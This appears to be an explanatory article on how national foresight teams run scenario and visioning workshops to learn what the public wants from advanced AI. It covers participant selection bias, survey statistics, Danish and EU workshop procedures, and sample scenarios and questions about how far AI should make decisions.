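# Scenario workshops in national foresight as a way to learn what the public wants from advanced AI, and how their selection of participants fails

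## What national foresight teams do and why their workshops might be used for AI

Foresight is the organised study of possible and desired futures, meant to inform present decisions rather than to predict what will happen. The Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's page *Foresight activities and work on the future* describes it as exploring the different paths that development might take, with the opportunities and problems along each. Governments use foresight for decisions that will bind them for decades when good evidence covers only the next few years, as with pensions, power grids or schooling.

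A national foresight team does foresight for a whole country. It may sit in a prime minister's office, in parliament or in a government think tank, and its best-known product is a long-term report. Finland's government sends Parliament a Report on the Future once every electoral term, and a permanent parliamentary Committee for the Future responds to it (Heinonen, *Finnish National Foresight Process and Practices for Evidence-Based Decision Making*, 2023). In Lithuania, the government think tank STRATA worked with Vilnius University, the Office of the Government and a parliamentary committee on a strategy for 2050 (Vilnius University, *Strategy Lithuania 2050 Developed Using Foresight Methodology*, 2022). Spain set up its National Office of Foresight and Strategy in January 2020, and the office reports directly to the Prime Minister and his chief of staff, according to its own slides (Oficina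 Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia, *Miramos al futuro para cambiar el presente*, 2025).

Much of a national foresight team's work is desk research. The Spanish slides list megatrend analysis (the study of large, slow changes such as ageing), horizon scanning (the search for faint early signs of change) and scenario planning, with working groups of outside experts who comment on the drafts. Teams also hold workshops, lasting a day or two, with officials, experts, interest groups and sometimes ordinary citizens. In a scenario workshop, which the Danish Board of Technology popularised in the 1990s, participants criticise prepared scenarios and then write their own visions and proposals for action. In a visioning workshop, they write visions without first seeing scenarios.

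### Scenario, vision and public preference

People who commission these workshops often confuse three different products, and the confusion does real damage when the subject is AI.

A scenario is a short, coherent account of one possible future, written for comparison with others. *Futures of EU democracy* (Dujardin, Goran and colleagues, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, offers four. In one of them, large technology companies grow into corporate states and turn political participation into a commodity, run through tokens. The study does not present this as likely, and describes all four scenarios as extremes meant to sharpen thinking by contrast. The Finnish government's latest set of four, in *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (Valtioneuvosto, 2025), also includes a "world of tech giants" in 2045. The similarity is some evidence of what worries foresight professionals,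 but it is hardly evidence that such a future is coming, and no evidence of what Finns or other Europeans want.

A vision describes a future that its writers want. In a modest one from the Spanish slides, a customer at the hairdresser's looks through cuts that an AI system has suggested, and a human hairdresser still does the cutting.

The same slides give figures for a scenario and a vision of Spain's ageing population up to 2050. In the baseline scenario, past trends in employment and productivity continue, Spain loses 3.7 million people of working age, 1.1 million fewer people have jobs, and the economy grows by 0.3% a year. The vision is a target that the office calls desirable, in which the employment rate reaches 80%, 1.5 million more people have jobs, productivity rises by half, and the economy grows by 1.5% a year. Officials and experts can write both the scenario and the vision without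 asking anybody else.

A public preference is what a defined population would choose among stated alternatives, knowing the costs and trade-offs. A hypothetical example is that most adults in Spain would rather wait three months for a human carer than have a care robot tomorrow. This specifies a population, two alternatives and a trade-off. A vision usually lacks all three, because it comes from whoever attended the workshop, and they had no alternative future to compare it with and were not told its costs or trade-offs. A workshop summary that says "citizens want AI to support human carers" on the basis of such visions therefore claims much more than the workshop found.

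### Stakeholders and citizen participants

A stakeholder is someone the organisers invite because they, or an organisation they represent, can affect the matter or be affected by it. A citizen participant attends as a member of the general public, regardless of expertise or official role. The same person could attend as either. A nurse whom a trade union sends to a workshop on AI in hospitals is a stakeholder, and she will probably feel bound to defend the union's position. If the organisers had drawn her name in a lottery of residents, she would be a citizen participant and could change her mind.

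The Lithuanian team at first kept the roles of citizens and experts separate. Vilnius University reported that by April 2022 STRATA's researchers had held ten discussions with citizens, one of them with Lithuanians living abroad, to hear their hopes and fears. Experts attended three other workshops to build the scenarios. The Republic of Lithuania's *Lithuania's vision for the future 'Lithuania 2050'* (2023) separates the groups less clearly. It credits about 2,500 contributors, including the State Progress Council, businesses, universities, student organisations and "other citizens", but the total doesn't show how many took part only as members of the public.

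Calling a workshop "participatory" does not tell readers whether the public took part. Dujardin and colleagues studied citizens' support for democracy, among other things, through "participatory workshops with experts". That is a legitimate way to write scenarios, but a reader who skims the abstract could easily assume that citizens were in the workshops. *Forms of participatory futuring for urban sustainability* (Neuhoff, Simeone and Holst Laursen, 2023) reviews 103 publications on how cities involve people in thinking about the future, and finds the term used just as broadly. It sorts the field into three forms: scenario-building by experts from several disciplines, policy exercises that join government, industry, universities and civil society, and public exercises whose main aim is learning. In the 18 articles on expert scenario-building, organisers sometimes informed the public but did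 not directly involve it.

### Workshop, assembly and poll

The same budget could instead fund an opinion poll or a citizens' assembly. A poll puts fixed questions to a large sample. In an assembly, a group of residents meets for several sessions to hear evidence, deliberate and agree on recommendations. Organisers normally recruit the group by civic lottery. They invite residents at random, then draw again among those who accept, so that the group matches the population on chosen traits such as age and education. The table gives typical arrangements, but individual cases vary a lot.

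| | Scenario workshop | Citizens' assembly | Opinion poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | A few dozen, often by direct invitation | Roughly 50 to 150, by civic lottery | About 1,000 or more, from a random sample or an online panel |
| Time from each person | One or two days | Several weekends | Minutes |
| Material supplied | Several scenarios | Briefings and witnesses from different sides | The wording of the question |
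| Result | Visions and proposals for action | Recommendations, usually after a vote | Percentages |
| Good for | Finding needs, objections and options that the organisers missed | A considered judgement on a set question | Measuring how common an opinion is |

Reporting a show of hands at a 30-person workshop as a percentage is a mistake, however well the workshop was run, because the group is too small to give a precise estimate of public support. If a pollster draws 1,000 people at random and half of them favour a proposal, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. With 30 people, the same formula gives about 18 points. A workshop that splits 15 to 15 is therefore compatible with support from about a third to about two thirds of the population, and that assumes a perfect random draw, which workshop organisers hardly ever attempt.

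Polls have the opposite problem. They can measure a population accurately, but many respondents will give their first thoughts on a system they have never had reason to consider, without having been shown the downsides. In principle, citizens' assemblies come closest to a public preference as defined above, because their members come from a defined population and see alternatives and trade-offs. But assemblies are slow and expensive, and somebody must frame the question beforehand. Workshops seem most useful at that stage, for working out which alternatives to put to an assembly or include in a survey.

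### Why people who work on AI policy are interested

Much of what a government must decide about AI concerns which goals to pursue. Engineers can estimate how often a system wrongly refuses claims for disability benefit, but a computer science degree gives nobody more right to decide whether faster decisions are worth losing an official with whom claimants can argue. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on the early management of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph to argue that AI needs continuing democratic oversight, which technical experts cannot sustain by policing themselves. *HispanIA 2040*, from Spain's National Office of Foresight and Strategy, similarly distinguishes "the how" of building an AI industry from "the what for", though it credits twelve experts and no citizens with working out the answer.

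Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, including systems that developers expect but have not yet built. Lay people cannot say whether a future system will follow its instructions or how soon it will arrive. But they know what it is like to wait for a diagnosis, look after a parent or lose a trade, and they can say what needs a technology should serve before anyone has made it. Visioning workshops rest on this idea, and the EU project CIMULACT used it to collect visions from more than a thousand citizens in thirty countries. Expert foresight often starts from the technologies instead. *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Finnish Committee for the Future, sets out one hundred anticipated radical technologies and examines what each could mean for society. Such a list is useful in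 a workshop, but it doesn't show which of these technologies people would want, or on what terms.

Neuhoff and colleagues collect further reasons from the literature for including people. Residents have practical knowledge that researchers lack, and participants learn from taking part. An open process also reveals existing attitudes, may spread the benefits of change more evenly, and makes decisions more legitimate. These are scholars' arguments rather than measured effects, and the claim about legitimacy in particular depends on whether the public thinks the participants were fairly selected.

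Timing is another argument for using these workshops for AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments could still change its course easily, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, firms, habits and laws have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, adds that in the early stage, those closest to the development work may be the only people who know the likely uses and consequences. It recommends early and continuous collaboration among stakeholders. That would bring both developers' knowledge and their commercial interests into the discussion.

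AI probably makes the dilemma worse. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, points to AI's rapid development, its opacity, its spread across sectors and the risk of cascading failures. Opacity means that the effects take longer to understand, while rapid development and wide use mean that systems become hard to change sooner. A ministry can then end up depending on a system whose consequences are still unclear.

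Organisers hold workshops early because a technology is easier to change then. Since no one can yet list its effects, they ask participants about needs and limits. Collingridge might not have been persuaded, because he had little faith that anyone could foresee the social effects of a technology. He advised governments to prefer technologies that they could still correct after finding a mistake. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reread his work in light of newer concerns with accountability and public engagement. Public engagement is compatible with Collingridge's advice, and the organisers of a good workshop on AI would ask participants which decisions they want to keep reversible, as well as which future they like.

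### Three grounds for doubt

All this assumes that the workshop is a sound instrument, and there are three reasons to question that.

One source of error is who takes part. People willing to spend a Saturday on the future of AI very likely hold different opinions about AI from people who are not. This difference is called self-selection bias, and recruiting more people in the same way does not reduce it. Direct invitation also skews the sample, since organisers tend to ask people they already know. Neuhoff and colleagues report that it remains unclear whether exercises of this kind reach beyond those who traditionally hold power. Selection errors are also the hardest to repair, because no later step can recover the views of people who were absent.

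Organisers and facilitators also steer the discussion. Organisers choose the question and write the scenarios, while a facilitator, who runs a table or the whole room, keeps time and helps to write the result. Even small choices, such as a scenario's title, can influence participants. The four scenarios by Dujardin and colleagues include "Technocratic Governance Overreach" and "Big Tech Power Grab". These titles are harmless enough as prompts for policymakers, but if a team gave them to citizens and then reported that the citizens disliked both futures, the finding would mostly reflect the team's choice of words.

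The last doubt is whether anyone has to act on the results. Dujardin and colleagues warn of "theatrical or token participation" and ask for feedback that shows citizens what their contribution changed. A ministry can hold a workshop, publish the participants' visions and change nothing, and participants can't make it respond unless someone has promised a response in advance. The problem is greater for advanced AI because many of the decisions are made by companies, often foreign ones, that have no obligation to respond to a national foresight report.

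## How a workshop runs, step by step

Two European procedures are documented well enough for another team to copy. One is the scenario workshop of the Danish Board of Technology, a body the Danish government set up in 1986 to assess new technology. The other is a visioning workshop that the EU project CIVISTI developed and the later project CIMULACT ran across Europe.

### The Danish scenario workshop

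*Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) explains the method through the Board's 1992 project on urban ecology, meaning how towns could use less energy and water and produce less waste. Andersen worked for the Board, so the paper is partly an organiser's account.

A subject suits the method if it is broad enough to involve a choice between different kinds of technology, and if people already agree that something has to happen locally. The participants must also have some power over the subject, and at least some of the decisions must still be open. Urban ecology easily met these conditions. The Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro took place that year, there was broad political agreement in Denmark that towns had to change, and residents, councils and local firms could all help change them.

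The organisers invite citizens, policy-makers, business representatives and experts. With equal numbers of each, a workshop of 24 would include six citizens. Andersen and Jæger defend the mix because each group brings its own experience, and they found that it started conversations between people who lived in the same place but did not normally talk to each other. Participedia's *Scenario Workshop* (2012), an entry in an online encyclopedia of participation methods, describes the citizens as knowledgeable residents whom organisers choose for their stake in the issue. That makes them closer to stakeholders than to members of the general public. The finished plan also belongs to the whole mixed group, so a ministry should not present it as what citizens want.

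The organisers write the scenarios before anyone meets. In 1992 they wrote four, each about two pages long, and each told the story of a day in a family's life in 2010. The scenarios differed in who acts (the local authority, or households and the market) and in how people save resources (through technology or through changed habits). For example, a family could save water with a programmable tap or by choosing to use less.

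| | People change their habits | Technology does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Local authority or community leads | Low-rise, high-density housing | Block of flats |
| Households and the market lead | People's solar house | Intelligent house |

In the high-tech story for individual households, a Mr Hansen rings his kitchen on the way home so that the freezer will move a ready-made "eco-meal" to the microwave. He often works at home on a screen and can get lonely when the others are out, and on Wednesdays the whole family goes folk dancing. The loneliness is useful because a story in which everything went well would give participants little to criticise. A short analysis followed each story, with measures such as electricity used per person per day, waste recycled and washing water reused, so participants could compare four different ways of life on the same measures.

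All four scenarios met the environmental criteria that Denmark had officially agreed for 2010. This was clever because it kept the discussion on the two questions that were still open, who should act and how, rather than on whether to save resources. But no scenario represented the views of participants who thought the criteria too weak or too expensive.

Each participant then attended two workshops of 20 to 25 people. In the first, people in the same role, such as residents or officials, met their counterparts from the other three towns and developed visions using the scenarios as a prompt. If all four roles met this way, the project had 80 to 100 participants, with five or six in each role from each town. The organisers used the reports from these meetings as material for the second round, held in each town. There, people from all four roles met, split into theme groups by experience and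 interest, agreed on a common vision and wrote local action plans for energy, water and waste.

Andersen and Jæger value the first round for the exchange of ideas between towns. It probably also helps the citizens, who can work out what they think before they have to say it in front of an engineer.

A team that cannot afford both rounds can run the standard version, which takes two days and has three phases.

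1. **Criticism.** Participants say what is good and bad in each scenario, drawing on their own experience. They do not vote for a favourite or judge which future is most likely, and the facilitator has to stop the discussion from turning into a contest. They may take single elements from several scenarios and combine them.
2. **Vision.** Participants use what came out of the criticism to write visions of their own.
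3. **Realisation.** Theme groups turn the visions into proposals for action and name the obstacles, which may be financial, organisational, political or technical. The whole room then clarifies the proposals and puts them in order of priority. The final plan describes the leading ones in detail and gives somebody responsibility for each.

Because of the rule against choosing a scenario, a workshop is not designed to show which one people preferred, though the client who commissioned it may well ask.

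Participedia describes the steps for a single group of 25 to 30 in more detail. After hearing all four scenarios, the participants split into four groups, and each group analyses one scenario, writes a vision and elects someone to present it. All the participants then merge the four visions into one, choose four themes from it and regroup by theme. Each person states one idea for action in a single sentence and explains it in more detail. Each theme group votes for its best three ideas, and all the participants vote again on the remaining ideas, about a dozen in total. At the end, they have an hour to fill in an anonymous questionnaire, where they can say whether they agree with the vision statements. The questionnaire is worth keeping even when time is short, because it lets anyone who went along with the group disagree privately.

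Running a workshop is slow and expensive. According to Participedia, finding and inviting the right people takes a lot of time, and organisers may have to start several months ahead.

The 1992 project produced a report and a national plan for urban ecology, which the organisers presented at a public conference in January 1993. The Danish Ministry of the Environment later carried out part of the plan. This is a good result, since many participatory exercises change no policy, but it is hard to say how much the workshops contributed. Political agreement on the need for change came before the workshops, and the ministry might have done some of this anyway. In an evaluation shortly afterwards, participants described an important learning experience that had prepared the ground for better dialogue in their towns, but nobody monitored what happened there in the long run.

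The choice of towns is a further weakness. The organisers picked four towns of different sizes, but all had to have some good experience of urban ecology already. This was reasonable in one respect, because people who have tried something know where the difficulties lie. But the resulting plan was for the whole country, and the workshops could not show how towns with no experience, or bad experience, would have received the same scenarios. A health ministry would make the same mistake if it discussed scenarios of AI in hospitals only with the hospitals most satisfied with their software.

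Andersen and Jæger acknowledge that it is hard to get a national effect from work in four places. Scaling up takes a lot of time and money. In their experience, the method works best when a "customer", at any level of government, needs the results and wants to use them. That customer has to accept that nobody can describe the product in advance.

### The visioning day

CIVISTI, short for Citizen Visions on Science, Technology and Innovation, ran from 2008 to 2011 and looked for new subjects for European research by asking lay people first. Rask, Timonen and colleagues described the plan in *Scanning Blue Skies, Feet on the Ground* (2009), while the project was under way. They objected that most European foresight projects consulted policy-makers and technical experts but neglected citizens, and that the results focused on research, development and competitiveness.

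Seven countries would each hold a day-and-a-half workshop with about 25 people. Organisers would collect names from population registers or through newspaper notices, then choose among them by sex, age, education, occupation and place of residence. A newspaper notice, which Rask and colleagues treat as an alternative to a register, leaves much more room for self-selection bias, and balancing ages and occupations afterwards does not remove it.

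Each panel was to write ten visions with the help of four or five facilitators. Each vision had a name, a description of a page or two, and notes on who would benefit, what harm it might do, and what knowledge, policies or resources it would require. The note on harm was the closest the procedure came to asking panels to consider trade-offs.

The Danish Board of Technology coordinated CIMULACT (Citizen and Multi-Actor Consultation on Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time) from 2015 to 2018. The project used a one-day version of the workshop in 30 countries, the 28 then in the EU plus Norway and Switzerland. The workshops took place in the winter of 2015–2016, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *CIMULACT*. The 1,088 participants wrote 179 visions, about six per country, or one for each table.

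Every country was to invite around 36 people. The organisers wanted the greatest possible variety rather than a representative sample, on the theory that more kinds of people would bring more perspectives. They defined six age groups, from 16 up to 60 and over, and planned to seat one person from each group at every table. They also spread four levels of education and a range of occupations across the tables, and recruited from both urban and rural areas. This is a sensible way to collect ideas but a poor way to measure opinion, because each age group gets a sixth of the seats whatever its share of the population.

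Even so, the participants were somewhat older and better educated than the plan required, though the organisers called the deviation slight. Some countries had paid professional recruiters. Others recruited participants themselves, which caused problems at the Italian workshop in Milan. Many of its 31 participants already belonged to the organisers' network, and most came from the city. The workshop was held on a Saturday and offered no payment apart from a gift, and the drop-out rate was 30%. The Milan team concluded that people who trusted the organisers were more engaged but felt less obliged to turn up than people whom an agency had recruited and paid.

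A few days before the workshop, participants received a magazine that introduced the idea and gave them questions to think about. The day followed a fixed script. A head facilitator ran the room, and each table of six to eight people had a moderator, who was told to help everyone speak and to keep their own opinions out of the discussion. The group first agreed on simple rules for respectful discussion, then worked through eight steps.

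| Step | What participants do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Past memories | Tell the table about the hopes and difficulties that they, their parents or their grandparents had 30 to 40 years ago | Personal stories and a sense of how much can change |
| Pictures | Choose one or two from a set of about 100, explain the choice, and note hopes, dreams and fears for the next 30 to 40 years | Notes about oneself, one's family and society |
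| Clustering | Sort the notes by what they have in common, then look at the other tables' results | Groups of ideas, from which each person picks one or two |
| Guided imagination | Listen as a facilitator leads them on an imaginary journey into the future | Time for each person to think alone |
| Individual futures | Write one or two very short stories of a desirable future, with why it matters and to whom | Several stories per table |
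| Shared futures | Merge, extend or choose among the stories | Two draft visions per table |
| Dot voting | Look at all the drafts and silently put a sticky dot on the better of each table's two | Non-binding advice to each table |
| Final visions | Work up one draft on a template, present it, hear comments and revise | One vision per table |

The talk about the past is mainly meant to stop people from assuming that the future will resemble the present, though it also turns strangers into a group. Someone who remembers offices before computers can more easily accept that work could change again. The guided journey borrows from autogenic training, a relaxation technique, and gives quieter participants a moment when nobody is talking over them.

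The pictures guide participants somewhat as the scenarios do in Denmark, but much more loosely. A group from several disciplines chose them from the partners' suggestions. It looked for everyday scenes relevant to social problems and a balance of men and women, and it excluded advertising. A team running the day on AI would have to decide whether to include a picture of a humanoid robot, which would probably lead to more visions about robots.

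Participants brainstormed about a future 30 to 40 years away, but their individual stories were framed around 2030 to 2040, then only about 15 to 25 years away. This mismatch may not matter much for housing or schools, but it would matter a great deal for AI, so organisers should also fix one date and keep to it.

Participants could start their individual stories from a fear, but the future had to be desirable, so they had to describe a world in which people had overcome or prevented the danger. This rule limits what participants can express about a subject like advanced AI. Someone who thinks that a certain system should never exist can still describe a good life without it. But the rule makes it easy to write a story in which the problem has already gone away, without saying who solved it or what people gave up to do so.

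In the dot vote, participants compared the two drafts from the same table, and each table then kept one. The dots therefore cannot rank subjects across the room. If one table had written the two most popular drafts in the room, both about health care, one would still have been dropped, while a draft that hardly anybody liked could have survived at the next table because the other draft there was even less popular. The organisers also asked people to consider clarity, uniqueness and creativity as well as importance, so someone could have given a dot for the writing. The researchers who designed the workshop think unusual opinions may drop out during this vote and during the earlier merging of individual stories.

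Researchers extracted 29 social needs from the visions, and more than 100 experts, stakeholders and citizens then used these to draft proposals for research. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, this produced 48 research topics, and Commission officials, experts and project partners refined 23 of them. The Danish Board of Technology reports that more than 3,400 people also commented online. Because so many people worked on the text after the workshops, experts had many chances to change the citizens' meaning.

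### What CIMULACT's participants thought of the day

Before going home, participants filled in an anonymous form with 19 multiple-choice questions and a space for comments. The organisers collected 964 forms, a return rate of 89%. Of those who answered, 64% were very satisfied with the content and 73% with the practical organisation. About 89% agreed or strongly agreed that their table's vision expressed their personal views. Finally, 93% said they would take part in a similar event, and almost 99% thought the EU should hold more of them.

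Even if all 124 people who returned no form had been unhappy, about 57% of everyone present would still have been very satisfied with the content.

It is less clear what else the answers mean. The researchers who analysed them had also developed the workshop method, and they list several reasons for caution. People answered on the spot after an eight-hour day, and may have been kinder than they would have been at home a few days later. They may also have been rating the atmosphere or the catering. Posting the form later would have created a different problem, because people who liked the project would have been more likely to return it. The form also did not ask for age, sex or education, so nobody can tell whether younger or less educated participants had a worse time than the rest. One can add that the figures leave out people who signed up and stayed away, as in Milan. The questions also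 could not show whether another 36 people from the same country would have written similar visions, which a ministry would need to know before relying on them.

Only about 30% strongly agreed that the visions would "inspire the future", while strong approval on the other items ranged from about 40% to 75%. About half agreed less strongly. At least one of the published figures for this item must be wrong, because 29.9% strongly agreeing, 49.9% agreeing, 20% undecided and 5.7% disagreeing add up to 105.5%.

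The researchers conclude that participants were sceptical about the impact of their work, but "unsure" would be fairer, given that about 80% agreed at least to some extent. The researchers also admit that the survey's wording is vague. It doesn't specify what sort of change it means, so some people may have meant that the day would inspire them personally, and their confidence in EU policy could be lower than the figure suggests. Participants may have doubted their impact because they distrust non-binding consultations or suspect that the EU puts competitiveness ahead of what citizens want, but the survey could not test these explanations. They may simply have been realistic, because the organisers had told them beforehand that their influence on policy would be limited.

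### Giving scenarios at the start, or withholding them

Neither project tried both openings on comparable groups, so the case for each has to rest on how the procedures work.

Scenarios give people something definite to object to. A resident with no opinion on urban ecology can still say that she would hate to live like Mr Hansen, and the organisers will learn more from her reasons than from the dislike itself. Scenarios also present expert knowledge in a form that lay people can use, particularly with a page of figures attached. Because all four Danish towns discussed the same four stories, a difference between the reactions of two towns, or of residents and businesses, could be evidence about those groups. In CIMULACT, two tables might write about entirely different subjects, leaving little to compare.

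The drawback is that the organisers decide what can vary between the scenarios. The Danish axes covered who should act and whether to rely on technology. Participants who cared most about what the new houses would cost, or who would get to live in them, could say so, but they had to bring it up themselves while everyone else was discussing the scenarios. If the organisers have overlooked something important, four well-written scenarios may lead participants to overlook it too.

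Starting without scenarios avoids that problem, at least partly. In Milan, the recurring theme was a wish for education and work to become more flexible and closer to people's needs. A ministry that opened with four scenarios about AI would learn a good deal about those scenarios, but not whether participants would have mentioned AI unprompted.

The visions it gets in return are often vague. CIMULACT's researchers acknowledge that citizens' visions seldom contain measurable targets, and suggest that a narrower subject might produce more specific visions, which experts would find harder to water down. ETIP Bioenergy's *10 Citizens' Visions on Socially Inclusive Bioenergy Actions* (2024) reports on a narrower exercise, in which 87 citizens in Austria, Sweden, Italy and Bulgaria spent a full day considering bioenergy in the year 2055. They first learned the basics, and were then told to imagine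 waking up in 2055, making coffee and looking out of the window. The visions they ranked highest include both benefits and a list of disadvantages, which is sometimes candid. An Austrian group that wanted strong regulation, possibly under a government of experts, noted that this would restrict individual freedom and could fail if the people in charge were compromised.

A Swedish group in the same exercise wanted "impartial AI" to guide energy choices with red, yellow and green lights. The drawbacks it listed included biased algorithms, lost jobs and a potential loss of human control, although nobody had given the participants a scenario about AI. But they called the system impartial while listing bias as a risk, and they did not settle how much bias or how many job losses they would accept in exchange for better advice. A criticism phase with two or three contrasting scenarios could have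 pushed them to address this.

The organisers still influenced the visioning day by choosing the magazine, the pictures, the template and the rule that futures must be desirable. Outsiders can read a scenario and complain that it is slanted, but few people who read a finished vision will see the pictures that helped to prompt it. A team that withholds scenarios from participants should therefore publish everything else it gave them.

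For advanced AI, the argument for showing scenarios at some point is stronger than it was for housing. Everyone has lived in a home and can judge a story about one, but hardly anyone knows what living with advanced AI would be like. Without scenarios, participants will have to extrapolate from films, the news and the assistants on their phones. A team with two days could use both procedures, provided that participants write down what they want before they read and criticise the scenarios, because they cannot forget scenarios they have already read. If they then revise their visions on the second day, the changes will give the team some idea of how much the scenarios influenced them.

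## Setting the question and writing scenarios of advanced AI

A health ministry that asks "How can AI shorten waiting lists?" has already decided that AI belongs in hospitals and that waiting is the main problem. Participants can rank uses of AI. Some will say they would rather have more nurses, but a facilitator who keeps to the agenda will note the remark and move on. Scenarios narrow the choice further, because a participant has to think of any arrangement they omit alone, with limited time and in front of strangers.

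Experts usually decide what goes into the scenarios. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore new technologies. In 21 of them, participants could only rank, comment on or choose among the options, and in 19 of those 21, experts alone had written the scenarios. The review quotes an earlier scholar who called scenarios "always selective and political". Every team has to leave things out, but it can do so deliberately and tell participants what it omitted.

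### Questions that lay people can answer

Lay people can say who should benefit from AI, which decisions a person must keep making, what pace of change is acceptable and which risks are worth taking. They cannot forecast when AI will be able to do a given job, and their guesses mostly reflect the newspapers they read. Experts are not very good at forecasting either.

Most questions a ministry brings mix the two kinds. Workshop organisers can fix this by turning the factual part into a supposition and asking about the rest. The figures in these examples are invented.

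| The ministry's question | What to ask instead |
|---|---|
| When will AI replace family doctors? | Suppose that AI diagnoses as well as a family doctor. What should a person still do at the appointment? |
| Will AI destroy more jobs than it creates? | Suppose that firms earn more and employ fewer people. Who should get the extra money? |
| Is AI safe enough to decide on disability benefit? | Officials take three months and wrongly refuse 4 claims in 100. AI takes a day and wrongly refuses 5. Which would you choose, and why? |
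| Will advanced AI cause a catastrophe? | How likely would a catastrophe have to be before you wanted development to stop? |

The last rewording is useful where experts disagree widely about a risk, because participants only have to say how much of it they would accept, not estimate it. The ministry can then compare their answers with whatever estimates exist at the time.

### A public dispute as a workshop question

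In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand over authority to such systems and in many cases should. She also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give people orders. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said that people would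 want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also named cases in which deployment might have to slow or stop, including severe job disruption. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

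The slogans from this dispute would make bad workshop questions. Hardly anybody will say yes to "Should humanity surrender its free will?", and hardly anybody will say yes to "Should hospitals ignore a system that saves lives?" A team could get either headline from the same thirty people. But the remarks that Mills collected concern definite areas (safety, defence, research and the distribution of resources), and participants can discuss a decision from each:

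> Suppose that an AI system makes these decisions better than the people who make them now: whether an ambulance comes to you first or to somebody else, whether a military drone fires at a person, which diseases publicly funded scientists study, and how much each family receives in benefits. Which one of these answers would you choose for each decision: (1) a person decides without AI; (2) AI advises, and a person decides; (3) AI decides, and a person can overrule it; (4) AI decides, and nobody can overrule it in an individual case; or (5) nobody should build a system that could do this? How much worse would people's decisions have to be before you changed your answer? Who should be able to take the decision back from AI later?

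Without the fifth answer, everyone would have to accept that the system exists. The question about taking decisions back is relevant to Amodei's distinction, because a parliament that can withdraw a system's authority next year has given up much less than one that cannot. Some participants will also object to the supposition, because there is no agreed measure of a "better" decision about family benefits. The facilitator should record that objection as an answer.

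The card names no company, because the discussion could otherwise turn into a vote on Anthropic or OpenAI. Before using the card, the team should show it to one person who would welcome a handover and one who would dread it, and change the wording if either thinks it favours the other side.

### Four scenarios on two axes

The Danish organisers built their four stories of urban living from two axes, and the same technique works for AI. Suppose a team wants to discuss hospitals in 2035. The first axis could be whether governments let companies develop AI as fast as they can or hold development back, and the second whether a person or an AI system makes the final decision about treatment. Each of the four combinations outlines one story, which needs more detail in practice.

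| | A person decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies develop AI as fast as they can** | The hospital's newest system reads Marta's scan better than any doctor, but by law a doctor must study the case and sign. She waits five weeks for the signature, and the doctor then explains everything to her. | The system reads Marta's scan and books her operation the same afternoon. The next day it gives her place to another patient, and nobody at the hospital can tell her why. |
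| **Governments hold development back** | Since 2028 a treaty has stopped companies from building more capable systems, and a doctor whom Marta knows reads her scan with software from that year. Her brother has an illness that faster research might have cured by now. | Under the same treaty, the hospital lets an old and thoroughly tested system decide on the cases it handles well. Marta has her result in two days, but the system still misses some rare tumours that a newer one would have found. |

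All the stories follow the same patient, each contains something to like and something to dislike, and none has a title. They allow someone who wants to slow AI down to say so and see the possible downsides of doing it.

If the team replaces the first axis with "technical progress is fast" and "technical progress is slow", the hospital in the lower row still uses old software, but only because engineers have run into difficulties. A participant who wants governments to hold AI back can then only hope that the engineers fail. When her group has to turn its vision into proposals, it will find nothing in the story to propose, because nobody in it decided anything. If the axis were European against American ownership, companies in all four stories could be developing AI at full speed, and the group would discuss only who owned them.

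*Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), from the German non-profit appliedAI Institute, offers three projections for the next 36 months: Plateau (5% probability), Continued Pace (50%) and Accelerated (45%). They differ only in how fast capabilities improve. In Plateau, progress slows because current methods hit diminishing returns or unforeseen bottlenecks. The institute says that it has left out regulation and society's response, and that these are not full scenarios. This is reasonable for a firm or town council that has to prepare for whatever happens, but in a workshop about what people want, it would make the speed of AI seem beyond anyone's control.

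Every pair of axes leaves something out. The hospital stories barely touch on who profits from the software, which may matter more to some participants than who signs the form. A team can test the draft on a dozen lay people, and at the workshop it can ask everyone to write down what all four stories leave out before the criticism starts. Barnett and colleagues found 13 papers in which participants could alter what the researchers had drafted or give feedback that changed the outcome. In one, social housing tenants adapted scenarios about the security of smart home devices.

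### HispanIA 2040

Spain's National Office of Foresight and Strategy published *HispanIA 2040*, whose subtitle translates as "how artificial intelligence will improve our future", in 2025. It examines what AI could do for five national aims: modernising business, strengthening the welfare state, protecting the environment, improving security and defence, and reducing inequality.

In the prologue, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez writes that general AI does not exist and probably will not exist in this century. He welcomes the delay because it gives governments and civil society time to debate the technology and set limits to it. The delay would also have been a strong reason to ask citizens. The introduction adds that most experts do not expect an all-powerful AI, able to replace and control people, this century. The endnote to this sentence cites no survey of experts, and it concedes that some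 leading experts think AI could surpass people at all economically relevant tasks within 5 to 20 years, while others expect fundamental limitations to prevent the automation of many tasks for the foreseeable future. The chapter on inequality describes general AI as only "decades" away.

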